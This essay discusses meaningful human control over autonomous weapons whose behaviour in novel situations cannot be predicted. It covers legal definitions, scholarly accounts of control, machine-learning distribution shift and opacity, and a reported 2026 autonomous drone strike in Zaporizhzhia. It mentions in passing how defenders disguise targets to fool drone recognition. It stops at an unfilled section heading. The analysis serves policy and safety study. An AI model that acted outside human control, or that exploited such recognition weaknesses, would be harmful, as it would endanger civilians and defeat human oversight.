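# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons whose behaviour in new situations cannot be fully predicted

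## Autonomous weapons and the demand for meaningful human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Armed forces have used some of these weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles. Since 2013, diplomats, lawyers, engineers and philosophers have argued about whether all such weapons must stay under "meaningful human control". Such control requires people to have enough understanding of a weapon's use of force, and enough influence over it and responsibility for it, that the outcome counts as theirs.

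The requirement for meaningful human control is hardest to meet in a novel situation, meaning a combination of conditions that the system's design, training data and tests did not cover. A weapon may work as intended on the test range and then encounter a landscape, an enemy trick or a kind of civilian vehicle that nobody had thought of. Nobody can fully predict what it will do then, so it is unclear in what sense people control it.

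Most of the diplomatic debate takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts particular weapons. The legal background is international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage (the rule of proportionality), and to take precautions.

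### What makes a weapon autonomous

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the main American policy on the subject, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 edition used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new edition drops the word "human", but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning has hardly changed.

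The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) approaches the issue through what it calls the critical functions of a weapon. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists these as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets.

Both approaches apply the word "autonomous" to particular functions, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. Nathan Wood (2026) of Hamburg University of Technology adopts them in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. On his account, autonomous weapons can be purely mechanical or computerised, with or without artificial intelligence. But a drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a crew chooses everything it fires at.

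Autonomy in this sense also comes in degrees, and the U.S. distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons shows how small the differences can be. Under the Department of Defense's directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks on a road counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. A commander who sends a weapon to find any tank of a given model leaves the selection of targets to sensors and software.

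Homing missiles are close to the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The directive treats a missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximise the likelihood that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Under that wording, the same missile would presumably count as autonomous if a crew fired it into a wide area in the hope of finding a target. According to the online forum Just Security, it is unclear how the Pentagon interprets "specific target group". In theory, the term could cover a drone whose computer vision picks out a particular formation.

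### In, on and out of the loop

People often classify weapons by a person's place in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With humans out of the loop, people can neither approve nor stop attacks once the weapon is active.

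The remotely piloted drone is a clear example of a weapon with a human in the loop. In 2012 the British government told Parliament that all use of weapons by its Reaper, an armed drone then flying over Afghanistan, "depends upon commands from the flight crew". Article 36, the British NGO that gave the debate the phrase "meaningful human control", quotes the statement in *Killer Robots* (2013). Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) similarly describes the drones of that time in general as having relatively little automation, with a person in control of any weapon use.

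An air defence battery in automatic mode puts the human on the loop. Radar detects an incoming rocket, software classifies it and launches an interceptor, and the crew may have only seconds to cancel. UNIDIR names Israel's Iron Dome and the American naval system Aegis as defensive systems with a high degree of autonomy, and notes that they had raised little concern by 2014. Wood points out that anti-missile weapons and the active protection systems on vehicles often need no human supervision at all.

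A loitering munition can search an area and attack with no person in the loop. It circles until its sensors detect something that fits the target description, then dives at it. UNIDIR gives the example of the Harpy, which searches a wide area and attacks without anyone having approved the specific target. Other loitering munitions have a radio link that lets an operator choose the target or call off the dive, so whether a loitering munition is autonomous depends more on how it is used than on its hardware. The American directive classes both the automatic battery and the searching munition as autonomous because each can engage targets without further human input.

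The labels describe a person's place in the decision process but not what that person knows. In a memorandum for CCW delegates in November 2013, the NGO Article 36 (2013) imagined someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. That person is in the loop but, in the NGO's view, controls nothing that matters.

### Where the demand came from

On 26 March 2013, Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, told the House of Lords that fully autonomous systems would rely on artificial intelligence whose results "might not be fully predictable at a very detailed level". He then promised that weapons would "always be under human control".

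The NGO Article 36 questioned what the minister's promise of human control meant. The Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine note had said that it was only "a small technical step" from a drone that finds targets and reports them to one that fires based on its own sensor data. The note called this "entirely legal", provided that the system assessed the legal principles properly. The minister could therefore promise human control while his ministry's doctrine left room for attacks that no human had assessed. Article 36 observed that a human sets some parameters for every mission, so a promise that required only this would not rule anything out.

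It proposed a three-part requirement of meaningful human control over individual attacks. The operator and those who plan the attack must have adequate information about the target area, why the system proposes a given object as a target, the aims of the mission and the expected effects. A person must start the attack by a positive act. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens. One attack may strike several objects, but on this view control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each needed a new assessment of target, context and effects.

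The insistence on individual attacks rests on the view that applying the law requires human judgement. The rule of proportionality does not specify when civilian harm outweighs military advantage, so somebody has to judge each case. Article 36 objected to the doctrine note's reference to legal problems that a machine might "solve", because it held that the rules draw their force from people who are free to break them and choose to comply. It did not condemn every automatic weapon. For ship-mounted anti-missile guns and some sensor-triggered munitions, it acknowledged the usual defence that the operator understands the sensor and controls where and for how long it runs, but complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how to set those parameters.

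The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly and became less precise. UNIDIR found that by 2014 people were using it without saying whether they meant control over the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. Good design might satisfy a rule about weapon systems, but a rule about each attack requires someone to consider the circumstances at that particular place and time.

The fullest early statement is a briefing paper for CCW delegates by Roff and Moyes (2016), *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Heather Roff is a political scientist and Richard Moyes was managing partner of Article 36. They begin from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatever, and a person who presses a button on a computer's cue, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not supply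 control in any substantive sense. What lies between those poles is open to negotiation, and they propose four elements for filling it:

- Technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent. It should degrade gracefully when it malfunctions, and a user should be able to find out which goals and constraints it is working under.
- Accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the way the technology works and the context of use.
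- Timely human action and a potential for timely intervention. Someone must start the process while the information behind the decision still holds.
- Accountability to a certain standard, so that people know in advance that they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

Each element is a matter of degree. Roff and Moyes say that the more of these elements a system has, the greater the control, and that how much control is acceptable is a political choice. Their third element is looser than it first appears, because intervention may come from "another system, process, or human", and "timely" may mean picoseconds or days.

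In their account, meaningful human control depends mainly on operational predictability, which is how well a user can foresee what the weapon will do, where, when and to whom, in a given mission. A weapon's predictability can't be judged in the abstract, because the same munition's behaviour may be easy to foresee over open sea but hard to foresee in a city. A less predictable weapon, a more complex environment, a wider area and a longer running time all make the result harder for a commander to foresee.

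Roff and Moyes also worry that the word "attack" may be interpreted too broadly. International law does not say in practical terms how far apart the targets of one attack may lie or how long it may last. If autonomy allowed a commander to treat a week-long search of a province as a single attack, one decision at headquarters would satisfy any rule requiring human judgement for each attack. To prevent this, they want the demand for human control to include a rule that a weapon should not pass from one attack to another without a human order.

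### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Since 2012, a U.S. Department of Defense directive has required autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department does not define "appropriate" in the directive or explain there why it chose this wording over "meaningful human control", so its likely reasons have to be inferred from what the wording permits.

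The American formula allows the level of human judgement to vary with the situation. A level that is appropriate for a ship under missile attack need not be appropriate for a strike in a town. The formula also allows people to exercise their judgement early. Before development begins, senior officials must verify that a design leaves room for human judgement in the "planning and employment processes" for the weapon. A commander who studies an area, fixes a time and decides to launch has arguably exercised judgement, even if no one approves the particular strike that follows. A rule requiring human control over every individual attack might cast doubt on such weapons, which the American formula keeps available.

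The directive attaches substantial requirements to the formula. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with the commander's intentions, and must otherwise break off or obtain further input from an operator. The directive also requires readable interfaces, feedback on the system's status and training in the system's limits. Much of that list is consistent with Roff and Moyes's account, and Wood treats parts of it as a practical account of meaningful human control.

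"Human control" and "human judgment" differ less than the diplomatic dispute over them suggests, but they do differ. UNIDIR called "judgment" the more passive notion, and a person can judge a situation well without being able to affect it. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), criticises both phrases. According to PRIO's summary, she argues that each is vague unless it is clear why humans should be involved, and in what. The expert group that works under the CCW has since moved to a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

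### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a philosophical answer to Davidovic's question in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They want humans involved for the sake of responsibility, and they derive the kind of involvement needed from a theory of what makes people responsible for ordinary actions.

The theory comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when they had "guidance control" over it. First, the process that led to the action must respond to reasons, so that in a wide enough range of circumstances, a strong reason to act otherwise would have led to a different action. An agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help but cannot go out fails this condition, even if they recognise the reason to go. Second, the process must be the agent's own, which excludes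 brainwashing and manipulation. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made that method their own and cannot shift responsibility to the coin.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then extend the process beyond the human brain. If a commander acts through a weapon, the weapon's sensors and software are part of the process by which the commander acts, and the two conditions apply to the whole process.

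Responsiveness to reasons becomes "tracking". To make it exact they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what a person would believe if the facts were different. Suppose that an officer relies on a system to tell whether children are present at a target. The system tracks that fact if two conditionals hold:

- If children were present, the system would register them.
- If no children were present, the system would not register any.

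To be under meaningful human control, a weapon must track both the relevant facts and the relevant human reasons. Its output must vary with the facts, since a single correct output could be a coincidence. Its behaviour must also change if the people behind it have reason to hold fire. A probabilistic system can qualify without being perfect if it clears a reasonable threshold.

Their best illustration is an image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies without error. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to rely on the snow. It would label a husky in snow as a wolf, but the choice of pictures had hidden this flaw.

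The ownership condition becomes "tracing". Philosophers already use this idea to explain why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash even though he was in no state to control the car: he chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to the many people who design, buy, program and launch a weapon. They require at least one of these people to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

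The condition requires the same person to understand the weapon's limits and accept responsibility for its use. It would fail if programmers knew those limits well but assumed that only the commanders were responsible for the weapon's use, while the commanders accepted that responsibility but overestimated what the weapon could do. All the required understanding would exist somewhere in the organisation, but nobody would have both parts. The result would be a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one meets the conditions of fair blame.

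On this account, a human need not approve each strike, because people can exercise control at a distance through tools and rules. But following existing targeting procedures is not enough. Those procedures assume that officers can assess a new weapon's software, its vulnerability to tampering and its fitness for the particular battlefield, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that officers generally can. They conclude that the robots of 2018 would not be under meaningful human control if left to initiate attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment. They leave open that later weapons might be, in suitably restricted operations. An attack under meaningful human control can still be wrong. A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon to commit a war crime may satisfy both conditions, which is why she is responsible for the crime.

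### An unforeseen harvest

Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It reliably distinguishes tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or large farm vehicles. A careful commander can avoid this problem by sending it over farmland only at night, when enemy tanks are moving but farmers are asleep.

Suppose, going beyond Wood's example, that a storm is forecast and the farmers bring in the harvest that night. The commander's reasons are to destroy tanks and to spare civilians, but the weapon responds to heavy machines with powerful engines. On ordinary nights it would find only tanks, but now it also finds combine harvesters, so its targets no longer match the commander's reasons, much as the snow no longer matched the wolf. The statement "if that were a combine harvester, the weapon would not attack it" is false that night, and it was false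 on all the quiet nights before. The weapon had acted in line with the commander's reasons only because the farmers usually slept at night, which nobody controlled. A novel situation threatens tracking in this way, by removing a regularity that people had relied on without noticing.

Whether tracing also fails depends on who knew what. The commander in this example knew of the weakness and took a risk, so the farmers' deaths trace back to that decision. But if the developers had tested the weapon only against cars and lorries, and nobody had discovered that it mistakes a harvester for a tank, tracing would fail, because no one would have understood what the system could do.

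Some outcomes may still be traceable to people through the clause about being "in a position to understand". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users have a duty to check a system before depending on it, as a pilot should inspect the cockpit before being locked into it, and that designers have a duty to make such checks feasible. If a competent test team would have tested the system on a harvester, the outcome traces to the people who did not. If no reasonable test programme would have included one, the outcome traces to nobody. How often the second case arises is an empirical question.

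### Ban in disguise, or empty phrase?

Wood's article is also the most thorough recent criticism of the demand as campaigners usually put it. Wood argues that the most ardent advocates of meaningful human control often do not explain what it would look like in practice, and that some who do explain it set a standard no autonomous weapon could meet. If a human must direct or oversee every individual attack as it happens, any weapon with people out of the loop is forbidden by definition, and the supposed condition of use is a "ban in disguise". Such a rule would forbid anti-missile systems to which hardly anyone objects. It might even forbid weapons with no autonomy, such as a shell that scatters smaller munitions, if each thing they strike counts as a separate attack.

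Wood also rejects tracking, the requirement that a system respond to moral reasons. A thermostat does not respond to moral reasons. If its owner forgets to turn up the heating for a visiting colleague who must avoid the cold, the owner has failed in a duty but still had control of the thermostat. Similarly, a man who fires a rifle blindly into the air has no control over where the bullets land, but he controls the rifle and uses that control criminally. Wood adds that the law has never required weapons to respond to reasons.

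He wants people to exercise control beforehand instead of overseeing the weapon as it operates. They choose the weapon, the place, the time and the target description, and if they know the system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do, it extends their will as a grenade does. He contrasts this with software that recommends targets to a human analyst. By this reasoning, a person outside the loop can have more control than the analyst, who is formally in the loop but may come to defer to the machine so completely that the judgement is no longer human.

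Defenders of meaningful human control have several replies to the charge that the concept is vague. When states made this complaint at the CCW in 2015, Article 36 (2015) pointed out that some of them had promised, in the same statements, that weapons would always be under human control. A state that makes that promise should be able to explain how it will keep it. UNIDIR had already noted that the law of war functions despite other undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering". According to Roff and Moyes, the word "meaningful" was in any case a deliberate placeholder, indicating that negotiators still had to specify the control required.

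The defence that the term is a useful placeholder was stronger in 2016 than it is now. An April article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) blamed much of the deadlock at the CCW on states' insistence on using meaningful human control to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. That criticism is fair, because after more than a dozen years of talks states still haven't agreed on what the term means.

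The charge that meaningful human control is a disguised ban is weaker. Article 36 openly called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in the paper that introduced the phrase. It also allowed one attack to include several targets. Wood quotes Roff's later statement that the idea "is not, and has never been, an argument for direct physical control" over weapons. His criticism does apply to the strict reading, on which a human must take part in each engagement as it unfolds. Anyone who holds that reading needs to explain how it fits missile defence.

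The thermostat example is less damaging to the tracking condition than it looks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that a device's behaviour vary with the reasons of some relevant human in the chain, not that the device deliberate. They say people can secure this by simplifying the environment as well as by improving the machine. Keeping an anti-tank weapon away from farm vehicles is one way to simplify its environment. In this case the two accounts recommend much the same conduct under different names.

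Roff and Moyes disagree with Wood about unpredictability. For them, a weapon is outside its user's control to the extent that the user cannot foresee its effects. Wood says that unpredictability need not mean a loss of control, and that deploying such a weapon may instead breach the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets. Yet his own test depends on whether the user can reasonably foresee the outcomes, and he sets aside weapons that go on learning in the field. His grenade thrower knows roughly how far the fragments fly, but the commander in the second version of the harvest story has no comparable knowledge of the weapon. In that case, Wood's account offers little more reassurance than the accounts he criticises.

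However it is worded, the demand for meaningful human control can be met only if certain things are true of the people and weapons involved. People must be able to foresee how the weapon will behave where they send it and to change what it does, before or after launch. They must also be in a position where it is fair to hold them responsible for the result.

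## Why behaviour in new conditions cannot be fully predicted

A weapon can work exactly as its makers intended and still surprise the people who launched it. *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR (Holland Michel, 2020), distinguishes two senses of predictability that help explain this. A system is technically predictable if it performs in use as consistently as it did before. It is operationally predictable if users can foresee what it will do in a given mission, which is the sense that matters most to Roff and Moyes.

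A landmine is technically predictable but not operationally predictable. A well-made mine explodes nearly every time enough weight presses on it, and engineers can measure how often it fails. But the soldier who buries it doesn't know whether an enemy soldier or a child will step on it, or in which year. Conversely, a torpedo that fails one time in five is unreliable, but a crew that fires it at the only ship in an empty stretch of sea can foresee everything it might hit.

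The ICRC makes a similar distinction in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*. Reliability concerns how often a system fails, and predictability concerns how it will perform in a particular circumstance. The ICRC divides predictability into a narrow sense, knowing the process the system uses to carry out its task, and a broad sense, knowing the outcome. An engineer who completely understands the mine's fuse can predict its behaviour only in the narrow sense.

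Simple software does not guarantee a foreseeable result. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that older weapons such as the radar-seeking Harpy behave predictably because their tracking functions are simple, and that weapons built on modern machine learning need their own rules. They are right about the Harpy's technical performance, but a crew that launches one over a wide area still doesn't know which radar will be transmitting or what will be next to it. Machine learning adds uncertainty about how the weapon itself will perform to this existing uncertainty about the mission.

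### Open environments

Some automatic weapons avoid much of this uncertainty because of where they operate. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* points out that anti-missile guns on ships and trailers fire at inanimate targets and repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits, in fairly structured surroundings. But a weapon that searches a town or countryside operates in an open environment, where nobody can list in advance everything it might encounter. People invent new vehicles and change their habits, and armies send weapons to places the designers never considered.

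Rare conditions can also occur together. Suppose engineers have listed 1,000 such conditions, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of arising on a given mission. The chance that at least one arises is about 63 per cent, and the chance that two or more arise is about 26 per cent. The engineers could test the weapon under each condition in turn, but there are 499,500 possible pairs, and the list omits any conditions they did not think of.

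An autonomous system's response to such a combination depends on a chain of internal steps. *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, lists them: the system interprets sensor data, models its environment, takes account of goals and priorities, selects a course of action and observes the outcome. A misreading at the first step can alter every later step. Some systems may also modify their own logic after they enter service, and even an accurate record of past behaviour then describes an earlier version of the system.

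### Distribution shift

Weapons that recognise targets by camera commonly use machine learning. Engineers assemble labelled images, and an algorithm adjusts a model until its labels match theirs. The model may do badly on images that differ from those used to train and test it, a difference known as distribution shift.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model trained on vehicles in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They give no error rates, but they consider the underlying weakness, "brittleness", well documented in academic and industrial AI. Performance can fall quickly outside the training data, even after changes that a person would expect to be irrelevant. They also describe how performance can fall in conditions that the training data covered. Engineers might train a model on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe, adjusting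 it after each test. The adjustments would gradually fit the model to Europe and make it worse in tropical landscapes, even though its training data included them.

A military sensor company's video demonstration in October 2020 showed how odd the mistakes can be. According to Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an executive boasted in the video that the company's algorithm could tell military from civilian vehicles, but the algorithm marked a person walking in a car park and a tree as identical targets.

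A little notation shows why good test results do not rule out such failures. Let x stand for what the sensors record, y for what the object really is, and h for the recogniser, so that h(x) is the label it assigns. Let P be the distribution of the test cases, meaning how often each combination of x and y occurs among them, and let Q be the distribution of the cases the weapon meets in use. Then:

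- err(h, P) is the probability that h(x) ≠ y when cases come from P.
- err(h, Q) is the probability that h(x) ≠ y when cases come from Q.

Testers estimate err(h, P) from a finite sample, but the safety of people near the target depends on err(h, Q). Even an exact value of err(h, P) would not by itself limit err(h, Q). Let A be a set of cases that never occur under P, such as combine harvesters at night. The recogniser's labels for these cases do not affect err(h, P), so two recognisers could score identically in every test even if one labels all of A correctly and the other labels all of it wrongly. The faulty one would have an error rate in use of at least Q(A), the share of cases in use that belong to A, which could be as high as 100 per cent.

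To bound the error in use, one has to assume something about how P and Q differ. Two standard bounds are:

- err(h, Q) ≤ err(h, P) + d(P, Q), where d(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event.
- err(h, Q) ≤ C × err(h, P), if no case is more than C times as likely under Q as under P.

Suppose that one in 1,000 vehicles in the tests of the anti-tank weapon was a harvester, and that the recogniser mistook every harvester for a tank but got everything else right. Its test error is 0.1 per cent. On the night when the farmers hurry to beat the storm, 40 per cent of the vehicles in the area are harvesters, with the others in their usual proportions, so the error is 40 per cent. Both bounds equal this error, since 0.1 plus 39.9 and 400 times 0.1 are both 40. But to calculate either bound, the commander would have to have thought of harvesters and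 know how common they will be that night.

A shift can also change what images mean without changing the images themselves. In one province, nearly every pickup truck with a frame on the back may carry a rocket launcher, while in the next, such frames hold irrigation pipes. A recogniser trained on the first province will misidentify trucks in the second, even if they look the same on camera. Footage from the second province wouldn't reveal the problem unless someone found out what the trucks were used for.

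More data helps when it narrows the gap between training conditions and the conditions of use, but armies often lack such data, and no one can collect a representative sample of a war that hasn't started. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) lists the quality, availability and biases of data among the causes of unpredictable and possibly unlawful outcomes.

### Equal scores and false confidence

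Two recognisers trained on the same images can get the same test score and still behave differently in the field. Suppose that every tank in the images has a hot engine and a long gun barrel. One model may come to rely on the heat and the other on the barrel, perhaps only because training started from different random numbers. Both pass the tests, where the two cues always occur together, but they give different answers when shown parked tanks whose engines have gone cold. If each model errs on at most 1 per cent of cases in conditions like those of the tests, the two can disagree on at most 2 per cent of those cases, but in new conditions they may disagree on every case. The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow had the same flaw, and a model that relied on the animals' shape could have scored just as well.

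Letting the weapon attack only when the recogniser's confidence is high would not catch all such errors, because confidence need not fall when an object is unfamiliar. In a simple model with two labels, tank and lorry, the software adds up the evidence for "tank" and subtracts the evidence for "lorry" to get a number s. Its confidence in "tank" is then 1/(1 + e^−s), which is 88 per cent if s is 2 and 99.995 per cent if s is 10. The formula does not compare the object with the training images, so a harvester that is larger and hotter than any tank in those images may produce a higher s than a real tank does. The model has no third label to give it. Engineers can add a separate detector for unfamiliar objects, but they must tune it on examples, and the next unfamiliar object may not resemble them.

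Engineers usually cannot tell which cue a model relies on, so they may not discover that it relies on the snow or the engine heat before someone launches the weapon. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe two kinds of opacity that explain why. A system may be opaque in practice because it has too many connections for anyone to examine, or because engineers retrain it every few weeks, before a review can be finished. It may also be opaque in principle, because the model forms patterns during training that no person wrote, and nobody may be able to tell which parts of the resulting program reflect human instructions and which reflect statistics in the data. Wood and Rebera think that virtually every machine-learning system trained on large datasets is opaque in both ways.

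Once it has stopped learning, even an opaque model will generally give the same output whenever it receives exactly the same input. In the field, however, exactly the same input hardly ever recurs, and because the model is opaque, people cannot work out what output a slightly different input will produce.

Wood and Rebera imagine a security service whose recognition software flags an unarmed person as a threat. An officer checks the footage, sees no weapon, and dismisses the alert. If the same software controls an autonomous weapon beyond radio range, nobody can catch the mistake. The software's opacity also undermines precautions such as sending an anti-tank weapon over farmland only at night, because a commander who doesn't know which mistakes are possible cannot plan for them.

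They nevertheless believe that good judgement can mitigate many of these problems, as long as users have a minimal knowledge of what the system does. That requirement is reasonable in familiar conditions. In a new situation, though, users may not know the fact that matters, such as that the weapon confuses harvesters with tanks, and good character cannot give them that knowledge.

### Enemies and other machines

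Unlike farmers bringing in a harvest, an enemy would change conditions deliberately to fool a weapon. In the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to throw off the image recognition of Russian drones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. In the notation above, the enemy partly controls Q. An enemy that discovers a condition in which the weapon fails has every reason to create it as often as it can, however rare it was in the tests, so the average error is a poor guide to how the weapon will perform. Deception may also shift the danger, since a drone that fails to recognise a disguised propane tank may find something else nearby that fits its target description.

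Other machines add to the uncertainty, because each one changes the surroundings in which the rest operate. If six drones approach a fuel depot and the first one explodes, the cameras of the other five record smoke, flames and wreckage that may not have been in the training images. The problem is harder between opposing forces, because neither has the other's software and so neither can fully rehearse how their machines will interact. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe an autonomous border patrol that misinterprets warning shots as an attack and returns fire. If the other side has a similar patrol, the two could begin an exchange of fire that neither government wanted.

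### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian fixed-wing Molniya drones flew into Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. One of them killed three civilians, Tetiana Bubynets (19), Oleksiy Svirin (41) and Roman Karpiy (48). Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports the findings of a New York Times investigation, published on 24 August and based on interviews with Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and the forensic investigators who examined the wreckage. Operators had launched the drones towards a petrol station, with no radio link back to them. On the approach, the software selected what to hit, "most likely" the propane tanks covered in its training. The fatal drone did not reach its target. It hit the side of a block of flats instead, and the explosion killed people who had taken cover nearby.

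The conflict-data service METIS also records three civilians killed in the Zaporizhzhia district that day, which supports the death toll. The evidence that the drones were autonomous comes from the drones themselves. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an independent Russian news outlet's summary of the investigation, investigators found that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals, and that none was transmitting. Inside recovered drones they found a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia. Its contents were unencrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code that specified which kinds of object to attack.

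The missing antennas prove little by themselves. *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), an article on the trade site DroneXL, points out that an old-fashioned autopilot can also fly to fixed coordinates without a link. The computer and the recognition code make it much more likely that the software selected targets, but they show only what drones of this type could do. The claim that this particular drone had selected the propane tanks remains an inference.

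It is also unclear how much investigators recovered from the drone that killed the three people. Tom's Hardware writes that computer modules came from both this attack and intact test drones. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, refers to modules in the wreckage of other Russian drones. Meduza notes that Ukrainian officials showed the Times reporters two other drones, and that the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the article. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* describes a recovered Molniya with a different computer board, so the drones were not all alike. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, but nearly all the other evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is a party to the war.

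The reports also differ on what the operators chose. The Insider writes that they sent the drone to a specific petrol station. Hindustan Times mentions the petrol station but also says that they sent it "to an area without designating a target". Both may be accurate, because someone can choose a place without choosing an object in it. The weapon's classification depends on what the operators chose. If the station was the target, the software only determined which part of it to hit. That is close to last-mile autonomy, where a person picks the target and software guides the final approach. If the operators chose only a place to search, and the software would have attacked any suitable tank it found there, then the software selected the target and the drone fits the definition of an autonomous weapon.

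Tom's Hardware and The Insider both report that the drone failed to get past a building on its final approach, so the selection of a target is not what killed these three people. A drone with a human-chosen target and an ordinary autopilot could have hit the same building. The strike is therefore weak evidence that recognition software mistakes civilians for targets. It is better evidence of poor operational predictability, because the software may have recognised the tanks correctly and the outcome still depended on the flight path, the building and the people beside it.

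The reports allow a rough reconstruction of what the senders could and could not know at launch. They could know:

- the place they were sending the drones to, and roughly when the drones would arrive;
- the types of object in the recognition code;
- that nobody could watch, redirect or recall the drones after launch;
- that a petrol station in an inhabited city was likely to have civilians near it.

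They could not know:

- which tank, pump or other object each drone would select;
- whether each drone would clear the buildings on its final approach, though trials might have given them an estimate;
- who would be sheltering nearby at that moment;
- how the software would respond to anything the defenders had recently moved, covered or disguised.

Distribution shift may have added to the uncertainty. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, quoted by DroneXL, described the weapon as a preprogrammed tool trained in simulation to hunt specific objects. If he is right, it was trained on simulated scenes and then used in a real city under attack. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told the Times that the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes in order to fix them, which would mean they were using an inhabited city to find faults their tests had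 missed.

The deaths were still foreseeable. Anyone who sends an explosive drone to a petrol station in an inhabited city can expect that civilians may die, even without knowing which object the software will select, and remains responsible for accepting that risk.

Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called this the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Her claim covers only civilian deaths from Russian drones. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told the Times that Ukrainian drones in autonomous mode had killed Russian soldiers as early as 2024.

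### Shells and soldiers are unpredictable too

Armies have always relied on weapons and people that do not behave exactly as planned. Shells scatter, missiles lose their targets and frightened soldiers shoot the wrong people. A critic may fairly ask why autonomous weapons should meet a standard of predictability that nothing else in war meets. Wallach (2016) considered a version of this question in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, asking whether and when such weapons are inherently more hazardous than existing ones.

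Artillery shells differ from autonomous weapons mainly in that gunners know a good deal about the shells' errors. They can measure how widely shells scatter around the aim point, and the same physics applies in new terrain. They can also allow for wind and choose a safety distance. Recognition errors do not cluster around an aim point. If a searching weapon mistakes a harvester for a tank, the harvester may be several kilometres from the nearest real tank.

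Recognition errors also tend to occur together. Suppose an army launches 100 weapons, each with a 1 per cent chance of hitting the wrong thing. If the errors are independent, as they roughly are when shells have unrelated manufacturing faults, the chance of ten or more errors is less than one in a million. Now suppose all 100 weapons run the same software, which fails only under a condition that arises on one day in a hundred. The average is still one error per launch of 100. But launches on the other 99 days produce no errors, so they give a commander no warning that all 100 weapons will attack the wrong objects when the condition arises.

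The objection that soldiers are unpredictable too is harder to answer. Human minds are opaque, soldiers also meet novel situations, and some of them commit crimes on purpose. But a soldier who expects a tank and finds a harvester will usually recognise a farm machine without special training. A soldier in doubt can hold fire and ask, and a commander can radio that farmers are out tonight. Different soldiers also make more varied mistakes than identical copies of a program do. Wood and Rebera go further and argue that people can notice morally important features of a situation that no set of rules could capture.

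That philosophical argument does not show that soldiers make fewer mistakes. In some settings, software that never tires or panics may well do better. To find out which make fewer mistakes in new situations, researchers would need to compare soldiers and software in conditions that neither had met before. A comparison under familiar conditions cannot answer this, for the same reason that err(h, P) does not determine err(h, Q).

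## What testing before use can and cannot show

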